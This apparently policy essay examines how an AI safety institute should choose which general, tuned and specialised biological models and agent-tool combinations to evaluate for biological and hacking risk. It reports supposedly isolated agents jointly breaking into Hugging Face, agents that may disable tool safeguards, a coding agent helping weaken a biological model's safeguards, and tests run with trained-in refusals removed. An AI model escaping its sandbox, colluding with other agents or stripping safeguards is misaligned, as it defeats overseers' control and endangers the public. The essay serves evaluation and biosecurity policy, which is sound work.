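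The US government has other ways to find out about Hazel. CAISSI works on biosecurity and chemical weapons, and could test the model if the company agreed. On 29 September, several large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that include monitoring their own models for biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But customers, or officials in other countries, may take the lack of a designation as a sign that the whole model is safe.

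The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require reviews that cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. MeriTalk reports that the requirement would also apply after substantial modifications, which could include the fine-tuning that produced Hazel. But a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the NSA would need enough biologists to finish the reviews in time. The Commerce Department would decide whether a model like Hazel was covered.

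### One threshold or several levels

Under a single threshold, a model that scores 99 gets the same treatment as one that scores 10. A graded scale gives the institute more choices. It could rate each model from 0 to 3 in every domain:

| Level | What the model adds | What the institute does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a search engine | Monitors it |
| 1 | Makes a trained person faster | Screens each new version |
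| 2 | Lets a novice do work that normally takes training | Evaluates it fully |
| 3 | Does what no expert could do unaided | Evaluates it fully and briefs ministers at once |

Hazel might be at level 0 for hacking and level 2 for biology. The institute should base its response on the highest level, because an average would understate what the model can do in biology.

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed two broad frameworks that would treat more dangerous models more strictly. Senator Maria Cantwell wants NIST to write measurable standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get a stricter review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Covered models would need an independent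 audit before release.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This approach is closer to two levels than to a full scale, and the announcement doesn't give a test for deciding which level a model belongs to.

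Anthropic has privately proposed a threshold based on expected harm. Under its draft bill, a judge could suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The proposal covers more domains than Executive Order 14409, and measuring harm in casualties and dollars allows comparisons between them. But the threshold is a poor rule for choosing which models to test, because estimating the harm requires knowing what a model can do, who would use it and how.

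Every extra level also needs a test that can distinguish it from the one below. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that methods for evaluating severe risks do not yet exist and will take years to build. Four domains with four levels each have 12 boundaries, and most institutes could not support half of them with tests today. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is the best place to start, because a model above it gives people dangerous abilities they did not have before.

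## Specialised models: the case of biology

A hacking test cannot measure ESM3 or Evo 2, which are biological AI models that learn mainly from data such as DNA and protein sequences. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 AI models for biology released since about September 2024, including a small number of general chatbots. No institute could evaluate even a tenth of them in a year. An institute therefore needs to know whether any are dangerous enough to be worth evaluating and, if so, how to find them.

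### The main kinds of biological model

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Many stretches of DNA, called genes, contain instructions for building proteins, which carry out most of the cell's functions. A virus is little more than a set of genes in a protein coat, and it needs a living cell to copy itself. Most biological models work with DNA, proteins or the small molecules used as drugs.

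| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure predictor | a protein's sequence | its three-dimensional shape | AlphaFold |
| Protein design model | a required shape, or a target to attach to | a new protein | RFdiffusion |
| Protein language model | a protein sequence with gaps | likely amino acids for the gaps | ESM-2 |
| DNA language model | a stretch of DNA | a likely continuation | Evo 2 |
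| Drug design model | a target, such as a human protein | a small molecule that should bind to it | many company and university models |
| Predictor of viral traits | a viral sequence | an estimate of a trait, such as drug resistance | models that assess coronavirus variants |

AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. ESM-2 learned by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences, which also lets it estimate the effect of a mutation. If the model assigns the new amino acid a very low probability at that position, the mutation has probably damaged the protein.

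Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, can complete a common bacterial gene from its first part. It can also use neighbouring genes as context. Bacteria tend to keep genes with related functions close together, so *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* gives Evo the neighbours of a known gene and has it generate a new gene with a similar function.

Universities build most of these models, although companies have a larger share of the best-known ones. The United States and China together account for the majority. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. About one in five is a fine-tuned version of an older model, most often ESM-2.

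Developers usually release their work openly. In Epoch AI's database, 58% of models come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights, while 3.8% are available only through an interface the developer controls. Epoch AI found some kind of safeguard on 95% of leading chatbots but on only 1.4% of the other models.

Protein models are harder to safeguard than chatbots. A chatbot can refuse a request because the user has to describe what they want, but a protein model receives only a sequence or a shape, which doesn't show whether the user is a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Developers therefore have to use other measures, such as leaving viruses out of the training data or blocking certain inputs. The AlphaFold 3 website, for example, does not make predictions for some viral proteins.

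### The argument for including them

The case for putting biological models in an institute's remit has four premises:

1. General-purpose models may enable more people to attempt a biological attack.
2. Specialised biological models may enable an expert to cause worse harm than was possible before.
3. Harm on that scale is a matter of national security.
4. Rules written for general-purpose models miss the specialised ones.

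If all four are true, an institute that tests only chatbots will learn more about the likely attackers than about the worst attacks. Halstead made roughly this argument in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Smith, Rose and colleagues put a similar case to British ministers in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

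A simple product shows how the two kinds of danger fit together:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Chatbots mainly affect the first two terms, and biological models mainly affect the third. Because the terms multiply, expected harm would rise tenfold if chatbots doubled the number of attempts and biological models made a successful attack five times worse. This holds only if the same attackers benefit from both.

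The division of labour between chatbots and biological tools is less neat than the argument suggests. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, and lists open-source biological tools among the causes. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that chatbots and biological tools used together could both lower the barriers and "raise the ceiling of harm".

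### Do chatbots create more attackers?

The best evidence on novices in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, without teaching them the techniques. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading chatbots from mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

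Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be zero or a substantial gain. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed.

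Studies of written work, such as AISI's study of laboratory protocols, have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes another study, in which novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks done at a computer. Chatbots seem to help people far more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out.

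General-purpose models have also improved greatly since the trial began in June 2025, so a repeat with current models could easily find a larger effect. For now, the first premise has good support for planning but only modest support for laboratory work.

### Can biological models make an attack worse?

In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the most thorough assessment of what biological models could do at the time. The committee behind National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered three harmful uses, from simplest to hardest:

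- **Designing a toxin.** Existing tools could already do this, but the harm would probably be local, since a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Making a known pathogen more virulent.** Some tools might model particular features linked to virulence. They had too little data, and the biology was too complicated, for them to do much more.
- **Designing a virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

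On this evidence, the second premise was mostly a forecast. The tools worked best where the possible harm was smallest.

Six months later, researchers reported that they had used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They based the designs on ΦX174, a very small phage that biologists have studied for decades. When they made the designs in the laboratory, 16 worked.

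This was an advance on what the committee had described, because a model had written whole genomes that functioned. It did not quite refute the committee, which had been thinking of new viruses with epidemic potential. The team started from a known template with only about 5,400 letters of DNA. Chan and colleagues report that the 16 phages had substantially new sequences, but they also cite work showing that Evo 2's viable phage genomes stay close to known relatives. To start a human pandemic, a virus would need to reproduce in people, spread between them and evade their immune systems, and the phage experiment tested none of these abilities. As of September 2026, nobody had published an AI-designed new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

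**Evo 2 and its missing viruses.** Evo 2 is the larger and more general of the two models, trained on data from every major branch of life. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to matter and generate sequences around a million letters long. Sequences of that length are less convincing because they do not properly reproduce how real genomes arrange genes and repeated sections over long distances.

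*The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that excluding viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's training data weakened its performance on human viruses.

A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data included viral proteins. The filtered models performed worse on viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, and about as well on other proteins. But a little further training could restore the lost performance. An institute that finds an open-weight model harmless as released therefore cannot assume that every modified copy is harmless.

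**A small model and toxic molecules.** An experiment published in 2022 shows that a small, specialised model can be dangerous. Researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it search for them instead. Within hours, it had proposed tens of thousands, including some known chemical warfare agents.

This alarming result is good evidence that a small, narrow model can search for harmful designs, but much weaker evidence that it would make an attack worse. The experiment produced only designs on a computer. It did not test whether anyone could make the molecules, or whether they would be as toxic as the model predicted. Some of the known agents on the list were dangerous long before AI, so the model added nothing by finding them.

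**The Global Risk Index.** RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience surveyed AI-enabled biological tools and found 1,131 in eight categories. They chose 57 of the most advanced and rated each on how useful its abilities could be for misuse and on how mature and available it was (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red" (high concern) and 15 as "Amber" (needing follow-up). Several of the Red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity.

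A Red rating is a reason to test a tool, but it does not show that the tool would help anyone build a weapon. Vaccine designers want to know about the same mutations. More worryingly, the researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it. About eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open-source.

The evidence makes the second premise plausible but does not establish it. Progress since early 2025 has been fast enough that an institute should not assume the limits the National Academies identified will still hold in 2027.

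### Is this a national security matter?

A new pandemic would clearly threaten national security. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluators should put pandemics first, because toxins and diseases that do not spread between people harm only those directly exposed. On that view, a future model that could make a virus more transmissible matters more than the toxin-design tools of 2025, even though those tools already work.

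The argument is weaker on who would carry out such an attack. A pandemic would probably reach the attacker's own country, which gives most governments a strong reason not to start one. However, Halstead estimates that thousands of people could already make a virus from scratch without AI, and only one of them would need to want to start a pandemic. States already have experts and laboratories, so a model might help them proportionally less, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

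The earlier hard cases largely support the fourth premise. EU law seems not to cover the downloadable version of ESM3, the American designation covers only hacking, and no current rule uses the old biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Lowering a compute threshold would not solve the problem, since Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data now limits biological models more than compute does. A rule aimed at large companies would not solve it either, because the 57 leading tools have developers in 24 countries.

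### Three replies

Sceptics reply that a biological design does no harm on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone still has to make an AI-generated sequence and test whether it works. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that a model can directly exploit a software flaw it finds, but a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

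This is a strong argument against the fear of sudden mass misuse by amateurs. In the trial, 144 of 153 novices failed to complete the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory. The argument is much weaker against the second premise, which is about experts who already have laboratories. A better design could save these experts many failed experiments, although they would still have to run some experiments.

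The bottleneck may also ease. Automated laboratories are improving. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could already take the first steps in choosing and running biological models for a user.

Another reply is that the models lack the necessary data. Scientists have huge collections of DNA sequences, but far fewer measurements of what the sequences do, such as how a change in a virus affects its spread. The National Academies considered this shortage one of the main obstacles to designing a new pathogen.

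But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) acknowledges that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If larger models need only sequences, the shortage will protect us less than it seems to. Even if they need the scarce measurements too, scientists are trying to end the shortage because those measurements would help them develop medicines. The shortage is therefore a reason to monitor new datasets in addition to the models.

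Most biological models are harmless, and many are very useful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus would change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on protein design and structure prediction. Even among the 57 advanced tools in the risk index, 29 needed no immediate action. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 tools the researchers found, but the researchers rated only those 57, so there may be other Red tools among the rest.

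This reply is correct, and is the best argument against licensing the whole field. A rule that delayed every university protein model would hinder a lot of research and prevent very little harm. But an institute that reads papers and tests a few models doesn't delay anyone, so the reply affects only how long its list should be.

### How to choose a few from hundreds

An institute could choose by task, by training data or by capability.

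An analyst can sort a thousand models by task fairly quickly, because developers normally describe what their model is for in the first lines of a paper. Epoch AI has used language models to filter about 34,000 candidate papers. An institute might, for example, ignore models that classify cells in medical images and look more closely at those that predict viral traits or design genomes.

These task labels are crude, however. Protein engineering and drug design make up nearly half of Epoch AI's database, so flagging every model in them would include hundreds of harmless ones, but ignoring both categories would miss the toxic-molecule model. A broad model such as Evo 2 does not fit under a single task. Zakaria also warns that fixed categories miss risks that arise when tools from different categories are combined in new ways.

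A model trained on data from dangerous viruses deserves more attention than one trained on data from yeast. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels, which they designed to control who can use the data. An institute could also use these levels to choose which models to monitor.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
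| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

Developers know what data they will use before they train, so a criterion based on training data can be applied in advance, which is also one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. Information about the data is often public. Epoch AI could identify training datasets for 1,009 of the 1,196 models it covered, and 38 of those 1,009 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

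Developers can apply the same idea to their own work. *Protein Set Transformer*, a model of viral genomes, was judged low-risk by its developers partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. This is a sensible first check, but a small share of a very large dataset can still contain many dangerous viruses, so an institute should also ask for the number.

An institute that started at level 1 would have a long list of models to monitor. That level includes the structures of viral proteins, some of which are in the Protein Data Bank, the most popular dataset in the field. Epoch AI's database has 159 models that used the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold, which is older than the models in Epoch AI's database, was also trained on it. Starting at level 3 would give a much shorter list, but it would leave out Evo 2, because its developers removed the relevant viruses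 from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as preliminary and want experiments to check how much each kind of data contributes.

**Capability.** Pannu and colleagues would have evaluators begin with what a model can do, rather than with the lists of dangerous pathogens that governments have long kept. A list cannot include a virus that does not exist yet, and it can give officials a false sense of security. They adapt categories that biologists already use to review risky experiments, such as work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity. For each category, they give examples of a matching "capability of concern" in AI. As of 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of these examples, a model that could produce viral variants able to evade immunity.

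This approach targets the danger most directly and does not depend on how a model was built. Like any capability rule, however, it is circular. Biological models partly avoid this problem because the paper that introduces a protein model usually reports in detail what it does well, whereas nobody knows everything a new chatbot can do. Halstead therefore recommends that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities. Such a review is inexpensive and creates no new hazardous knowledge, though the findings may need to stay secret.

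The table applies the three methods to four cases, with the data line at level 3.

| Model | Flagged by task? | Flagged by data? | Flagged by capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Probably not |
| Toxic-molecule model of 2022 | Only if all drug design counts | No | Yes |
| Evo 2 | Yes, as genome design | No | Yes, because of the phage results |
| Predictor of variants that evade vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

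Judging models by capability gives the most sensible answers, but only because researchers had already published the worrying results. Before 2022, a reader of the paper on the drug model would have learned only that the model found promising medicines. Judging by task and data is useful for models whose abilities nobody has explored yet.

An institute could therefore use task and data to decide which papers to read, and capability to decide which models to test. It could build on the work of RAND, which is building an observatory that will search for new biological tools automatically, sort them first with a language model and pass the important ones to experts. The detailed results will be reserved for trusted governments. If the next review also found 13 tools of high concern, testing them all would mean testing almost as many systems as AISI has tested in a typical year, which is about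 15. Several tools might share one test, which would reduce the cost.

The institute should monitor data as well as models. The National Academies recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, adopt an "if-then" strategy. If someone published a large dataset linking viral sequences to virulence, for example, officials would start checking whether new models could predict virulence. This could give them months of warning, since developers need the data before they can train such a model.

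### What an institute could safely test

An institute must not run the obvious test of a biology model, which is to ask it for a more dangerous virus and then make that virus. Doing so would create the threat that the institute exists to prevent. Chatbot testers rarely face this problem, because they mostly check whether a model will reveal or explain things that experts already know.

It is safer to test how well a model predicts the results of published experiments, because the testers do not need to make anything. Evo 2's developers did this for their own safety evaluation, using ProteinGym, a public collection of experiments on how mutations affect proteins. Testers can compare a model's accuracy on viral proteins with its accuracy on other proteins. A model that is unusually accurate on viral proteins deserves a closer look.

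Some tests need a laboratory, because a computer often cannot tell whether a new design would work. Pannu and colleagues describe a "peaceful proxy" approach, in which testers have the model design something harmless that requires similar skill to designing something dangerous. For instance, a useful enzyme could be a proxy for a toxin, and a phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria, could be a proxy for a human virus. Britain's new biosecurity initiative will have its own laboratory, which could run such tests.

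However, using phages as a proxy for human viruses can mislead. Evo 2's training data included phages but not human viruses, so a phage test would make it look more dangerous than it is. The same test would understate the danger of a model trained mostly on human viruses.

Chan and colleagues warn that a model can do well on some computer-based biological benchmarks by picking up simple patterns, such as sequence length, without learning any useful biology. There is also no agreed way to convert a score into a level of danger. SecureBio expects the risk to rise gradually as models become more helpful, with no single clear threshold.

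An institute can still measure the uplift from a biological model if it compares the model with the best older one and with ordinary laboratory methods, rather than with an internet search, as it would for a chatbot. A new protein model that is 1% better than a public one adds little, even if the task sounds dangerous.

An institute should find biological tools easier to access than chatbots. Of the 57 advanced tools in the risk index, 47 had at least one open-source component, so an institute could study much of the field without asking permission.

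AISI has started to study specialised biological models. Seven of the 12 researchers on the study by Maiwald and colleagues work there. The team trained protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters and tested their predictions against published experiments on viral and non-viral proteins. It released neither the trained models nor the filtered data. However, the team built these models for research and did not evaluate another developer's release. CAISI's predecessor listed biomolecular design among the abilities it wanted to evaluate, but neither body appears to have published a test of a specialised biological model from an outside developer.

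## Models, systems and agents that use specialist tools

An institute that tests ESM3 on its own would learn what an expert could do with it. Most people cannot run ESM3, but a general-purpose model may be able to run it for them. If the institute tests and lists ESM3 and a chatbot separately, it misses what someone could do with the two together. It therefore has to decide whether each entry covers a single model or a combination.

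### Four possible units

An agent is a model that can plan, use other software and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Most leading chatbots can now work this way, so it is often better to test a model together with the software it uses than to test the model alone.

| Unit | What it is | What could make it a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | One fixed table of parameters | Any further training |
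| Tuned version | A general model with extra training for one field | New training data, or training that removes refusals |
| System | A model plus its filters, tools, databases and time limits | A new tool, a looser filter or a bigger budget |
| Group of agents | Several agents that divide up work and share results | More agents, or a better way for them to communicate |

Weights are the easiest unit to identify because two copies either match or don't. But the same weights can behave differently in different systems, and tests of a single agent may not predict what a group will do. The independent evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

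An institute also has to specify which safeguards it wants switched off. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models complete sensitive hacking requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% without the filters outside the model, which is how approved defenders get it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training, completed 95.0%. An institute that asked OpenAI only to remove the filters would still have seen the model refuse almost all the requests. It would have needed a version without the refusals trained into the weights.

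Developers change their models too often for an institute to repeat a full evaluation every time. OpenAI says it continually revises its models, so scores for the same model may vary slightly from one snapshot to the next. Model names don't reliably show these changes. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports broad gains in an updated life-science model that kept its old name.

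An institute could reasonably repeat the cheap screen after every announced change, and run the full evaluation only if the score moves by more than the usual noise or the screen cannot measure the change. For example, a screen made of written questions might show no difference if a developer adds virus data to the training set or connects the model to a laboratory robot.

The institute should also record how much reasoning effort the model was allowed. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum effort but tested safety at the lowest setting in use, because most people use the low settings. Maximum effort is the right choice for capabilities, but the institute should test safeguards at both settings, since an attacker can choose whichever works better.

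### Versions tuned for one field

Tuning can make a model more willing to help, more capable or both. OpenAI's last three hacking models differ in this respect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026. It trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat the general GPT-5.5 on every test, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). An institute that had already tested GPT-5.5 without refusals would have learned little from also testing GPT-5.5-Cyber.

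GPT-5.6-Cyber, a tuned model from August, had mixed results compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on the ExploitGym benchmark. On the harder ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did better within the usual limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports.

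Extra training made GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, more skilled. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, even when GPT-6 Astra does not refuse. In a test of finding website flaws, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of them and GPT-6 Astra found 32% (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026)).

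However, the tuning did not move the model across OpenAI's highest danger threshold, "Critical", because GPT-6 Astra had already reached it in September (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). A rule based only on whether a model has reached this threshold would treat the two models alike, while a rule that tracks the hacking frontier would need a separate entry for GPT-6 Cyber.

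OpenAI also has a life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, which it offers only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in a benchmark of laboratory research. In a separate test, it predicted what unpublished sequences of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, do. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores from human experts. Counting only the best attempt overstates how well the model does on a typical attempt, though a user can also make ten attempts.

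These models still read English and write code, so I would not count them as specialised in the same sense as ESM3, and an institute can test them with the tools it already uses for chatbots. But they need their own entries, because a hacking benchmark would miss what GPT-Rosalind's developer trained it to do, as it would for Hazel, the invented virology model. I would test a tuned version mainly in the field it was tuned for, and rely on the general model's results for everything else unless the screen shows something unexpected.

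### How an agent runs a biological model

Suppose someone with no training in protein design wants a new version of green fluorescent protein, a harmless jellyfish protein that glows. An agent could help as follows:

1. The user describes the goal in ordinary English.
2. The agent searches for a suitable design model and reads its instructions.
3. It downloads the protein's known structure from a public database and converts the file to the right format.
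4. It writes the code to run the design model, including which parts of the protein must stay the same.
5. It runs a different model to predict whether the new proteins would fold properly, then discards the poor ones.
6. It explains the results to the user and tries again if they are unsatisfactory.

The agent does the work that normally requires an expert, such as preparing files, choosing settings and interpreting error messages. It does not need to be better than the design model at designing proteins.

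Two items that an institute has separately cleared can therefore be dangerous together. Let *S* be what a novice can achieve on some scale, and let the danger level *T* be 100. With the agent alone, the novice might score 40, because the agent cannot design proteins well. With the design model alone, the score might be 10, because the novice cannot get it to run. With both, it might be 110. In symbols,

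*S*(agent) < *T* and *S*(tool) < *T*, but *S*(agent + tool) ≥ *T*

The numbers are invented, but no rule that looks at the two separate scores could detect the problem. Someone has to test the pair.

The Frontier Model Forum named this mechanism as its main concern in July 2026. Its brief concentrates on tools that help with design, optimisation or planning experiments, and leaves aside most tools for classification and quality control. The Forum adds that agents may be able to copy some functions of restricted tools from published papers and open-source code, and that they may ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards.

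Most of the brief's claims are about what agents "may" do, and it places the coordination of several advanced tools across a whole project "in the near future". It cites the study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that agents can choose and operate tools today, so the brief and the study should not count as independent findings.

### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested seven agents based on models from early 2026. They first asked the agents which biological tool would suit a given job. Six of the seven scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about what a tool does. Scores fell to roughly 30–70% when the questions described a realistic project, partly because several models refused to answer. The project questions also covered different content and may have been harder.

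The agents then had to run two tools, with ten attempts at each version of a task. One task was to redesign green fluorescent protein with the small, downloadable version of ESM3. Most of the agents could do it, but not every time. Many attempts failed because of a single small mistake, such as submitting a protein of the wrong length, which an attentive user might have spotted. Lee and colleagues did not let a user help, so their results may understate what a person and an agent could do together. However, they did not check whether any of the designed proteins would work.

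Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve the results. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that even a knowledgeable user would struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), splits a protein design project into a planning task and eight practical steps. Of the 15 models tested, seven refused every task. Eleven human experts also attempted three of the tasks. The table shows average scores out of 1 for the experts and the two best models.

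| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Run the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Pick the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choose a design strategy | not tested | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The experts had only an hour to write their plans, which probably lowered their scores. Those with practical experience of such tools averaged 0.94 on running the design tool, compared with 0.72 for the others. That gap roughly measures the skill an agent could replace.

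Success on separate steps doesn't mean that an agent can complete the project. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of that by multiplying the success rates. For Gemini 3 Pro, the only model that succeeded at every step at least once, the result is

1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027

or about 3%. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 24% chance of at least one success, but a novice might not know which attempt had succeeded. The estimate could also be too high, because the researchers installed the tools in advance and supplied the correct answer to each earlier step. However, both models date from 2025, and current agents would very probably do better.

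*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every agent tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots. The agents did worse when a task required new reasoning instead of published methods. Several researchers worked on both benchmarks. Their organisation, SecureBio, concludes that agents widen access to some technical steps but do not yet automate the whole process of assembling viral DNA.

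*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) provides the most direct measure of what tools add. It scores the risk from mutations that language models propose. The average score rose by about a third, from 0.359 when models answered in a single response to 0.475 when they could use tools over several rounds. Two models scored very slightly lower with tools. Tools were much less useful when they did not measure the property the agent was trying to improve.

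### Is the line between general and specialised models obsolete?

An agent that can run any tool gains the abilities of every tool it can reach, and anyone who can type a request in English can use those tools through the agent. On this argument, it makes no sense to have separate remits for general and specialised models.

Agents may also be able to change tools and help build new ones. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black found that a coding agent could help someone with no background in biology weaken a biological model's safeguards. They also point out that three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. Agents that write most of the code could shorten such projects. Righetti and colleagues conclude that the division is blurring, but not that it has disappeared.

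The main objection is that the specialist model still limits what anyone can design. If no tool can predict how a change to a virus would affect its spread, an agent that runs tools perfectly will not be able to predict it either. The results of *DRYLAB-Bench* fit this view, as do the costs that Righetti and colleagues estimate for AlphaFold 2. Training it cost perhaps $1 million in 2021 and might cost only $50,000 now, but the experimental data behind it cost about $12 billion. Agents can reduce the cost of programming much more easily than the cost of decades of laboratory work.

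In partial reply, Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent may not need a very good tool if it can filter the tool's output. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a tool's enzyme designs works. If a filter keeps 90% of the working designs and only 1% of the others, about one in 12 of the remaining designs will work. The laboratory then needs to test about 12 designs for each success instead of about 1,000.

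But that filter will usually be another biological model or a rule based on published experiments, so the agent is still limited, though by the best combination of tools rather than the best single tool. The objection still applies to properties that no existing tool can measure.

The objection also applies only to the worst possible harm. Even if the tool sets that maximum, an agent can increase the number of people able to cause it. So the distinction between general and specialised models is a poor reason to leave a model off the list, though it still helps in working out where a dangerous ability comes from and which experts should test it.

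### What this means for the list

Someone who thinks the line is obsolete would test agents and tools in pairs. Ten leading agents and the 13 tools that RAND's index rates "Red" make 130 pairs, but the same test for each tool could be used with all ten agents. Ten attempts per pair would take at most 5,200 hours of computer time under the four-hour limit that Lee and colleagues used. Reviewing the results would be harder, since Lee and colleagues found it impractical to read the full record of every attempt even for two tools.

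Tests tied to particular tools also go out of date quickly, as Cai and colleagues warn. They recommend measuring basic abilities that carry over from one tool to another. For example, an institute could give each new agent a harmless tool it has never seen and the tool's instructions, then check whether the agent can reproduce a known result.

Someone who thinks the specialist model sets the limit would have biologists evaluate each important tool once, and then track how easily agents can use it. An institute could measure this by having a standard agent try ten times to reproduce a harmless published result with the tool, and counting the successes. It could also watch for products that connect models to specialist tools, such as the free life-science plugin that links OpenAI's ordinary models, as well as GPT-Rosalind, to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

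Under this approach, a tool can need a new evaluation when a better agent comes out, even if the tool itself hasn't changed. For example, a new agent might let many more people use a protein model that only a few hundred specialists could operate in 2024. Each tool's entry should therefore record which agent the institute used and when.

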